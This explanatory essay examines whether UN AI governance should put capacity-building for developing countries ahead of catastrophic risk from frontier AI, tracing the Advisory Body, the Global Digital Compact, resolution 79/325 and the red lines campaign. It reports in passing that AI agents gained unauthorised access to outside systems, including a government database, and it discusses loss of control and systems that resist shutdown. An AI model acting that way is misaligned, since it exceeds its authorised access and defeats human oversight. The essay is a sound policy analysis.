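# Should UN AI governance put development and capacity-building ahead of catastrophic risk from frontier AI?

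## What the UN has been asked to do about AI since 2023

Since 2023 the United Nations has set up its first bodies on artificial intelligence (AI) in which every member state has a say, and states disagree about what those bodies are for. Many developing countries want them to work first on capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, institutions, computing power, data and money to use, build and regulate AI. Others want them to start with catastrophic risk from frontier AI, which is the chance that the most capable general-purpose systems will cause harm on a very large scale. A few companies in a few countries make these systems.

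The UN's power to bind states varies by organ. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly can create panels, set the UN's own budget and state its members' views, but its resolutions on a subject like AI do not bind states. The Security Council can bind them, because the UN Charter obliges every member to carry out its decisions on peace and security. It has only 15 members, though, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold a veto. The Secretary-General heads the UN's civil service, the Secretariat, and can convene experts, publish proposals and bring a threat to the Council's attention, but cannot impose obligations on anyone. Specialised agencies are separate organisations with their own treaties, members and budgets, and most of what they produce on AI is voluntary guidance and technical standards. A binding global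 rule on AI would therefore need a Council decision or a treaty, and a treaty binds only the states that join it.

Two specialised agencies took up AI early, and neither started from the fear of catastrophe. In 2021 the members of UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which frames AI as a matter of human rights and ethics. UNESCO also offers governments a "readiness assessment" to find gaps in their laws, skills and institutions. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) runs AI for Good, a yearly summit in Geneva on using AI for the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals for 2030 that UN members adopted in 2015. The ITU treats AI mostly as a tool that needs standards and wider access.

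In June 2023, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT, Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that the loudest warnings about AI came from its own developers and that "we must take those warnings seriously", as SBS, the Australian broadcaster, reported. He also said he would be "favorable" to an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to VOA, the US international broadcaster. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons, so the comparison implied inspection as well as discussion. Guterres acknowledged that only member states could create such an agency, though he could appoint advisers himself.

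### The Advisory Body's report

Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023, for 12 months. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point.

The Advisory Body's best-known finding is that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. The seven included the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The 118 countries included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one Eastern European state and no Western ones.

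People often quote the number of countries that belonged to none of the seven initiatives, 118, alongside the number that belonged to all of them, seven. The second number is less informative than it seems, because one initiative was a statement by G7 ministers, so only the G7's seven member countries could have belonged to all seven. The count also leaves out regional agreements and the UN's own texts, including the UNESCO recommendation. The first number is still a measure of how many countries were absent from the meetings where richer states were discussing AI, including its safety.

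The Advisory Body made seven recommendations. One, on knowledge, was for an independent scientific panel, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) among its precedents, that would write an annual report, quarterly digests on AI for the SDGs, and ad hoc reports when new risks emerged. Two concerned rules. The first was for a policy dialogue twice a year, where states could also voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents; the Advisory Body suggested that one meeting might concentrate on opportunities and the other on risks. The second was for an exchange to sort out the growing number of technical standards, whose makers do not agree on what words like "safety" mean. Three concerned capacity: a network of training centres, a global fund, and a framework for sharing the data that developers use to train AI models (partly a matter of rules as well). The seventh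 was for a small AI office in the Secretariat to support the other six.

By that count the report leans towards development, though it makes modest claims about what the money could buy. By a rough proxy, none of the world's top 100 computing clusters for training large models was in a developing country. Even so, the Advisory Body called it unrealistic to promise computing power that the wealthiest countries struggle to get. The fund would "put a floor under the AI divide", meaning the gap between countries that can develop and govern AI and those that can only use what others make. It might pay for shared computers for training small and medium-sized models, which could be used, for example, to teach farmers in their own language.

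On risk, the members declined to draw up a ranking. They called a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time "a fool's errand" and preferred to ask who is vulnerable and where. But they also commissioned a poll, and the poll did produce an order. In May 2024, 348 experts from 68 countries rated their concern that AI harms would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months, across 14 areas:

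- Damage to the integrity of information worried 78 per cent of them, and the use of AI by states in armed conflict 75 per cent.
- Inequality from the concentration of wealth and power came next at 74 per cent, then malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors at 72 per cent.
- Only two areas worried fewer than half. One was unintended autonomous action by AI systems, which includes loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act against human instructions and people can no longer stop or correct them. The other was unintended interaction among AI systems.

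This is weak evidence that experts think loss of control is unimportant. The poll measured how concerned people were that harms would grow over a period ending in November 2025, and it had no separate question on how bad the worst outcome could be. The organisers also drew up the invitation list from their own networks. The poll does support the narrower conclusion that in 2024 a broad international group of experts saw disinformation, war and inequality as the nearer problems.

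The Advisory Body's terms of reference included the idea of an international AI agency, but the Body decided not to recommend one "currently". After its consultations, it concluded that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It also saw limits to the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, through which countries share the peaceful benefits of nuclear energy in exchange for guarantees against weapons. Nuclear weapons are costly to build and hard to hide, and states control much of the material, whereas the Advisory Body expected AI weapons to be neither costly nor hard to hide and noted that private companies hold many of the strongest AI capabilities.

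The Advisory Body did, however, suggest possible thresholds for changing its mind: the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which it said the systems of 2024 did not show. States might then need an agency to set safety norms, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and verify compliance. They might also need to agree on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that are prohibited outright. The Advisory Body thought the agreement could include pooled research and shared benefits.

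The members recognized that waiting until such thresholds were reached might mean responding too late, because AI develops quickly and is opaque. They therefore proposed letting the scientific panel commission research on whether AI was approaching the thresholds, but states later did not give the panel that power.

### The Global Digital Compact

On 22 September 2024, three days after the report came out, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital cooperation. Earlier that year, the General Assembly had passed two resolutions that linked AI to development, one led by the United States and the other by China. The Compact also made this link, and a comparison of its drafts shows how strongly.

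The May 2024 draft, which appears in full in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), already had a "development-oriented" principle. States later added a thirteenth principle to its 12, on finance, capacity-building and technology transfer for developing countries. The draft also included a shared responsibility "to anticipate and mitigate risks". In the adopted United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, states recognise a need "to identify and mitigate risks" and to do so "in ways that advance sustainable development". They also added a phrase on scope, "in the non-military domain".

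The Compact was difficult to negotiate. Diplomats often close a text by "silence procedure", under which a draft counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. More than ten states objected to the Compact, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation (2024), a German political foundation. ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* contains the agreed text on AI. States promised to help developing countries "access, develop, use and govern" AI systems and direct them towards sustainable development. They also agreed to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which were the Advisory Body's first two recommendations. On the proposed fund, they only asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing.

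### Resolution 79/325

The two bodies still needed terms of reference. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, led the talks, which opened on 17 January 2025. By mid-May, states had gone through the first draft five times, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025). On 26 August, the UN General Assembly adopted the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote as resolution 79/325.

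The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. They write one annual summary report, and thematic briefs where they see a need, on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, a wording that favours neither camp. Two limits on the Panel's work matter more than this wording. The Panel synthesises and analyses "existing research", so it has no mandate to run or commission new studies. Its report must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The experts may tell governments that a danger is growing and what the evidence implies for different choices, but may not tell them to cap the training of large models or to pay for data centres in Africa.

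The UN General Assembly gave the Global Dialogue, where states discuss how to govern AI, a more specific aim, tied to development: AI should serve "the implementation of the Sustainable Development Goals" and help in "closing the digital divides between and within countries". Of the seven topics listed for discussion, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI comes first and capacity gaps second, but all seven are grammatically subordinate to the development aim. The resolution does not use the words "frontier" or "catastrophic", or refer to loss of control. Its closest phrase is "robust human oversight".

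States also excluded "artificial intelligence for military purposes" from the work of both bodies. They had already taken that subject to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which produced a separate resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). The new bodies therefore cannot take up the Advisory Body's call for red lines on weapons that select and engage targets autonomously. It is less clear how much else the exclusion covers. Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, warned in its commentary *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that it could leave out many dual-use systems, those with both civilian and military uses, but the wording does not require that reading. A commercial model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen is not plainly "for military purposes", and neither is a company's system that escapes its developers'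 control.

The table sets the Advisory Body's seven recommendations beside the terms of the resolution.

| Recommendation (2024) | Serves | Resolution 79/325 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Knowledge | Kept; one annual report and optional briefs, no commissioned research |
| Policy dialogue | Rules | Weakened; once a year for up to two days, no provision for sharing incidents |
| Standards exchange | Rules | Absent; compatibility of national approaches is a topic for the Dialogue |
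| Capacity development network | Capacity | Absent; encouragement to existing agencies to help within their own resources |
| Global fund | Capacity | Absent; voluntary contributions to support the Panel and Dialogue, including travel |
| Data framework | Capacity and rules | Absent; open data is a topic for the Dialogue |
| AI office | All of these | Absent; Secretariat support "within existing resources and mandates" |

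Development concerns shaped the wording of the mandate, but it created none of the three institutions meant to build capacity. It also left out measures sought by those who worry about catastrophe, chiefly incident sharing and research on thresholds.

### What the Group of 77 sought and gave up

Most developing countries negotiated through the Group of 77 and China (G77), with Iraq speaking for the bloc. At the opening session, the Group of 77 (2025) put the digital divide first and asked for a Dialogue with "a strong intergovernmental foundation". In February it proposed themes for the Panel, with five under opportunities, including AI for the SDGs, two under governance, and one under risks, "Potential risks of emerging systems". The G77 said the list was not exhaustive, but it gives a fair idea of what the bloc was focused on.

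The Group of 77 made the fullest set of demands on 14 March. It said both bodies should keep their focus on sustainable development. It wanted government representatives to make up the Panel's plenary, member states to elect its bureau, and independent scientists to staff the working groups. It also asked for fellowships or training for developing countries, and for a Dialogue with a separate track for governments that would end in policy recommendations or shared frameworks. It opposed a selection committee for the experts and a high-level review of either body.

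The first draft came five days later and took a different approach. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), from a civil society project on digital governance, describes a committee of 20 experts that the Secretary-General would appoint and an advisory committee of 40 that the Assembly would elect. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that by 15 May the draft instead proposed a single panel of 40 and an appointment committee. States would choose half of the appointment committee's members, and the Secretary-General would choose the other half. By June, the draft no longer included the appointment committee.

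Capacity-building gained prominence late in the negotiations. In the draft of 4 June, the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the list of topics covered it only with the words "capacity gaps". By the middle of the month the G77 had said that it could not support the text, according to Global Partners Digital. The United Nations draft of 24 June expanded those words into a full clause on access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills in developing countries, and added a paragraph on help from UN agencies. The drafts do not record who proposed each change, but the timing suggests that the G77's refusal led to the additions.

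The provision for an outcome became weaker over the same summer. The June draft foresaw a further Assembly resolution on AI governance. The next draft, which the United Nations issued on 17 July, replaced this with a negotiated declaration. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) called that text final and gave states until 1 p.m. the next day to object, but it changed again before the Assembly adopted it in August. Under the adopted version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in 2027, only hold consultations "to agree on common understandings". The final changes also restored a line giving "due consideration" to experts whom governments nominate.

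On the day of adoption the Group of 77 (G77) claimed to have shown "considerable flexibility" but said it was unwilling to compromise on its core priorities, "first and foremost" capacity-building. It did not name its concessions, but comparing its March demands with the final text shows most of them. Governments have no seats on the Panel, and there are no fellowships. The Dialogue has one plenary, which governments share with companies and civil society, and its only regular product is a summary by the co-chairs. The European Union had held firm on several of these points. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, its speaker named the Panel's scientific independence and the openness of the Dialogue as its constant priorities. The G77 got part of what it wanted on the review. The draft of 4 June said that both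 bodies "shall be reviewed" along with the Compact, while the final text says only that the Assembly "may" consider then whether to continue their terms of reference.

The G77 won provisions on capacity-building, but they are weakly worded. The June draft said that the Panel and Dialogue "shall contribute" to cooperation on capacity-building. In the final text, the Assembly "stresses" that their work will inform such efforts and "encourages" UN agencies to take it into account, within their existing mandates and resources.

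### The return of alarm

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and its programme balanced topics much as the resolution did. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026) lists four themes: opportunities and social effects, AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights.

By September the tone in New York was closer to that of June 2023. Shortly before the Assembly's yearly General Debate, Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats", according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The Security Council held a briefing on frontier AI the same month. In the debate itself, 128 of 194 statements raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, though that count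 doesn't show which side the speakers took. The UN's own summary of their concerns listed "equitable access" alongside control and accountability, much as Guterres had listed inequality alongside runaway AI.

States had settled the mandate a year earlier. They can amend it at any time by agreeing on a new resolution, but the only occasion they have named for possibly reconsidering it is the review of the Compact during the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

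## The case for putting development and capacity first

By the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, the Group of 77 had some wording on capacity-building in resolution 79/325 but little to back it. Uruguay, speaking for the group in Geneva, said that AI is "first and foremost, a development issue" and that "governance alone is not enough".

### How the argument runs

In a statement of 8 May 2026, the Group of 77 said that a small number of countries and corporations, mainly in the North, control the data, computing power and technology, and that developing countries "must not remain mere consumers". Two networks of civil society groups from developing countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, said in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) that a handful of US and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of the world's AI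 data centre capacity. Use is also concentrated. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, cites an analysis by the think tank RAND in which US language models drew about 93 per cent of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6 per cent. Website visits probably understate the Chinese share, since many people download Chinese models and run them elsewhere.

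In remarks that the United Nations published with the Scientific Panel's first report, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said of AI that "the benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist." *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that 28.8 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI between April and June 2026, against 16.2 per cent in the Global South. About a quarter of the world's population was still offline.

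How much poorer countries stand to gain is much less certain. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story, reports two very different estimates. The World Bank has said that AI could let developing countries achieve a century of development in a decade if they fix gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The IMF expects AI to add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right conditions, or less than half a percentage point a year. Both estimates depend on the condition that the G77 cares about.

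Third, a state that cannot examine an AI system cannot regulate it. Gill said before a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026 that many countries lack the capacity to test models from abroad or to prepare for incidents such as cyberattacks. He added that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Language makes the problem worse. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarizes a Scientific Panel brief, reports that users can get round a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. A country with its own testers might catch this where a developer that tests mainly in English could miss it.

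The last argument concerns the choice of forum. The Group of 77 called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI. Guterres said in Barbados that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Two years earlier, the Advisory Body had counted a similar number of countries, 118, outside the main initiatives.

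These four steps make a good case that capacity deserves the UN's time and money, but a weaker case that it should come before catastrophic risk. The third step bears most directly on safety, but it has a limit. A well-equipped regulator in Zambia could test a model before Zambians use it, but could not stop a company in California from training a dangerous one. The Group of 77 replies that rules without capacity would exist mostly on paper. On 13 May it warned against standards "that many countries may lack the capacity to implement".

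The bloc does not oppose safety rules. In the same month, it said that voluntary approaches alone cannot deal with "systemic risks", but the harms it went on to name were discrimination, bias and exclusion. It did not mention loss of control.

In Geneva the Group of 77 made four requests:

- States should treat capacity-building as "a permanent pillar" of cooperation. That means going beyond one-off training to strengthen universities, regulators and research centres, and transferring technology.
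- They should put the Secretary-General's options for voluntary financing into operation.
- They should use the Dialogue to arrange partnerships and technical help as well as to exchange views.
- They should connect the UN's parts better, so that the Scientific Panel supplies evidence, governments give direction and UN agencies turn both into practical support.

None of the four would constrain a frontier developer, but they reflect what governments said they wanted. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the consultations before the Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups ranked safety first. People who write to a UN consultation are not a representative sample of any group, but governments' preferences matter because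 governments vote at the UN.

### What the money would buy

Meeting the second request would cost money. States had asked Guterres for financing options in the Global Digital Compact, and he responded in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which sorts countries into five tiers. Countries in tier 0, "AI nascent", have unreliable electricity and internet connections, minimal expertise and usually no national plan for AI. Tier 4 countries train their own large models. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

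Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would help a first group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1, which means having basic computing in a university or ministry, a small pool of specialists and some pilot projects in areas like health or farming. Governments and foundations would supply most of the money. Technology companies might add a voluntary 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions, and creditors might cancel debts in return for spending on AI skills and infrastructure. He also suggested a platform for funders to coordinate and a service to match donated computing time or training with countries that want it.

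Divided evenly, $3 billion would give each of the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable about $33 million. That is too little to build frontier AI, but the Scientific Panel's brief on capacity suggests that countries may not need to. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel found that countries can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented computing power and local data. It also found that data, which countries can reuse most, gets the least investment. The UN Innovation Network's summary adds that task-specific AI applications have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture.

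There is less evidence that the training itself works. Guterres cited a German government course for policymakers and said that more than 87 per cent of its graduates had implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. But governments adopt strategies, not individual graduates, and the figure comes with no comparison to countries whose officials did not attend.

The fund has gathered endorsements but is still a proposal. In January 2026 the Group of 77 welcomed the financing report. In February Guterres asked for $3 billion, the top of his range, at a summit in New Delhi, as UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports. In July the South Centre (2026), a think tank that developing countries run together, asked the Dialogue to get the fund established. In late November UN News still described it as something Guterres "has proposed". The Barbados summit ended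 with a call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South, and participants suggested regional pools of AI chips. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions no pledge to the fund. A donor may have made one elsewhere, but the UN announced no opening date or first contribution at the summit.

A cheaper part of the plan has moved faster. By the New Delhi summit, 14 countries, six of them African, had nominated institutions to a UN-backed network for AI training and research, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*.

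### China's position and what it gains

China wrote much of the UN's language on this subject. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which China had proposed. In it, states resolved to bridge the AI divide, encouraged richer countries to share knowledge and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", and asked UN agencies to help within their existing resources. The resolution does not cover military AI or set up a fund.

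China's Resolution 78/311 deals mainly with development, but the country's official formula, published in October 2023 in its Global AI Governance Initiative, asks states to put equal emphasis on development and security. The Chinese word for security also means safety, so the formula can cover anything from accidents to the protection of the state.

Leading on capacity aligns China with a bloc of more than 130 states in an Assembly of 193. It also helps China on trade. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in resolution 78/311 the Assembly called for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The G77 went further in May 2026, saying that measures restricting "technology flows" risk widening the AI divide. It did not name the United States, and poorer countries have their own reasons to dislike such barriers, but the wording helps China's case.

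Capacity-building can also win customers for the countries that provide it. *UN Group of Friends reiterates AI commitment* (Zhang, 2025), published in the state newspaper China Daily, describes an event held by the group that China and Zambia founded at the UN to promote AI capacity-building. Pakistan's ambassador praised the Chinese model DeepSeek there as an opening for cooperation among developing countries. The event showcased a five-day course for engineers in Kenya, the first pilot of an international engineering federation's plan to train more than 100,000 African engineers in ten years. A course that short resembles the "isolated training activities" that the G77 now wants to move beyond.

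In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Guterres spoke at the opening of the AI conference there (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026), giving the Chinese-led gathering some UN backing. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion that policy specialists held a few days later. Speakers noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and described the organisation as more about optics than clear commitments. Participants also suggested that China had built more capacity abroad by releasing open models than through diplomacy. These are anonymous opinions from a US-hosted meeting, so they deserve some caution. But the low African membership is awkward for an organisation whose stated purpose is to help countries close the gap.

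### African governments want different things

The African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, takes a development-focused approach, but its five areas of focus include minimising risks as well as building capabilities and attracting investment. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes national leaders who took different positions at the General Assembly that September.

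Nigeria came closest to rejecting the risk agenda. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement. Shettima accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but weighed that against its uses in healthcare, education and farming. If the Scientific Panel is right about narrow applications and adapted open models, many of those uses depend little on the next frontier system, so limits on frontier AI might not deprive Nigeria of them.

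South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo made a case about bargaining and fairness, seeking a larger share of the supply chain and a hand in drafting the rules. A training fund would meet only part of these demands. Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, said that Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules" and tied this to the continent's critical minerals, which he wants African countries to process at home before export. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the Congolese prime minister, linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt and backed both the Dialogue and the proposed fund. Her foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had too little part in writing, according to Dunya News.

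Some African researchers ask for safety measures as well. *Reflections on AI governance from AI for Good Summit* (2025), by the policy research institute Research ICT Africa, recommends sharing resources for AI governance and strengthening the Seoul Commitments, in which AI companies promised in 2024 to define intolerable risks and plan for them. The institute wants independent audits and continuous testing added. These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the view that Africa wants development and the North wants safety.

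### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Scholars of AI ethics have made a more pointed argument for the development side. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to an open letter that had asked AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and overlooked harms that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. A speaker at a Brookings (2025) event on global AI safety related the point to the Global South: "The very idea of safety has been colonized. Safety for whom?"

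Critics of the focus on catastrophic risk argue that attention is scarce, so time spent on runaway AI takes time away from biased welfare systems and underpaid data workers. They also argue that warnings of catastrophe benefit the companies that issue them, because the warnings advertise how powerful their products are, give them a role in policy discussions as experts, and shift those discussions from their present conduct to a possible future.

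Civil society groups in the South say diplomats neglect many issues. Lean reports that the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance asked the Dialogue for a moratorium on AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as remote biometric recognition and spyware, and for a global facility for public computing power. They complained that AI summits in general had failed to deal with corporate power and the extraction of labour and minerals, but they did not single out talk of extinction as the cause.

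Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then rated their concern about different risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned respondents more in any case.

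This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed stock of worry, but much weaker evidence about the UN. A person can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, but a two-day Dialogue has a fixed number of hours, and a small mission in New York may have one diplomat for all digital issues. The experiments measured how people in two rich countries felt shortly after reading headlines, not how any institution divided its time or budget. Testing the critics' claim at the UN would require comparing agendas, staffing and spending before and after the alarm of 2026.

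The experiments are not relevant to the claim about companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the Security Council in September 2026, which fits the critics' account of whose views are heard. But a warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be true, and the only way to judge whether it is true is to examine the evidence for the danger.

### Do others already do this, and would anyone pay?

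One practical objection is that the UN would duplicate existing work. Its own agencies already assess countries' readiness and train officials, and development banks pay for some AI projects. Others have announced larger sums. A 2025 summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund, and the European Union announced €200 billion of AI investment, mostly within the EU.

In the financing report to the United Nations, Guterres replied that many of these plans were preliminary and that several had no clearly identified source of funding. Even if the African fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might be left with nothing. Existing UN funds have little expertise in AI and do not always pay governments directly. The gap in coverage is a real answer to the objection, but the UN's technology office, which led the work on the report, has an interest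 in a larger UN role. Guterres's worry about duplication and competing funds is also at least as strong a reason for the coordination platform as for another fund.

The other objection is that voluntary funds attract little money, and the UN's record on digital matters partly supports this. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) puts total commitments at $8.6 million by March 2026, more than two years after the fund's launch. That is less than 1 per cent of the smallest sum proposed for the Global Fund for AI. The comparison is a little unfair, because the older fund pays for coordination and small projects and did not set out to raise billions.

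Global health has better precedents, and Guterres relied on them. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. A charge on airline tickets has raised over $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a global health agency, and bonds nearly doubled the funding of the vaccine alliance Gavi in its first five years. But air passengers pay the charge as part of the fare, and Gavi's bonds are backed by pledges that donor countries made legally binding for 10 to 20 years. The AI version would instead rely on technology companies choosing to donate, and the G77 itself asked in Geneva only for "voluntary" options.

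## The case for putting catastrophic risk first

A country that waits years for a training fund loses time and income, but it can usually still build the skills later. People who want the UN to deal with catastrophic risk first think that countries might not be able to recover from a disaster caused by frontier AI.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, argued this to the Security Council in September 2025. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he said that scientists do not know how to design AI that will always follow instructions, and that future systems could operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control". He wanted governments to plan for this even if the probability is small. Countries have often regulated technologies such as cars and medicines after accidents. That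 only works if a society can still write rules afterwards, which might not be possible after an engineered pandemic or with an AI system that nobody can switch off.

The danger also crosses borders, so a strict national law gives limited protection. Companies can move to laxer countries, and people can copy software. To protect itself from a model that a foreign company is training, a country needs an agreement with the state where that company operates.

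That state may be less careful than the rest of the world would like, since its own companies collect much of the profit while everyone shares the danger. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems, including, according to Australia's prime minister, an Australian government database. At the Barbados summit in November, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that a frontier developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, as allAfrica reported. She also wanted a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off a model it had bought, but this would not stop a model that someone else was running abroad.

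The case for putting catastrophic risk first depends on scale and probability as well as irreversibility, because slow development also causes irreversible losses. Some people will almost certainly die because their clinics lack diagnostic tools. If the worst AI outcome would kill all eight billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of it means 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-hundred chance means 80 million. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability, and the case also depends on how much the UN could lower it. Advocates reply that waiting for better estimates is also risky, because diplomacy is slow. In 2025, states took seven months just to agree on terms of reference for two advisory bodies.

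### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign, and Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley helped organise it. That week, Bengio told the Council that about 200 people supported it. The organisers now count more than 300, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award.

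The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. More than 90 organisations have also signed, including the Chinese developer Z.ai and civil society groups from Bangladesh and the Gambia, so support extends well beyond Western safety researchers. The organisers also advertise 11 heads of state and ministers, but all of them had left office.

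Ressa and Bengio, who also signed, now co-chair the Scientific Panel. They cannot use it to recommend red lines, because its report must be non-prescriptive and they are only two of its 40 members. But governments that dislike red lines may still be more suspicious of the Panel's findings.

The organisers offer ten examples of red lines without endorsing any, and leave the final list to scientists and diplomats. Six would restrict what people do with AI:

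- giving it control over nuclear weapons
- using it to kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- passing it off as a human being
- producing child sexual abuse material or manipulating children
- manipulating whole populations with superhuman persuasion

The other four concern what AI systems can do, and are the most closely related to catastrophic risk from frontier AI. They would prohibit the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction, systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that people can't shut down immediately if they lose control of them. Several of the six uses already harm people, and the two military ones fall outside the mandate of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

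The organisers propose a treaty that national governments would enforce by licensing advanced systems, requiring audits and punishing violations. An independent technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check compliance. The Advisory Body had declined to recommend such an agency a year earlier.

The signatories want governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers suggest a more modest step by that date, in which either the General Assembly invites negotiations or a group of willing states launches them. They also hoped that the Dialogue in July 2026 would define red lines in an outcome document, but states had provided only for a summary by the co-chairs.

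### The Security Council takes up the subject

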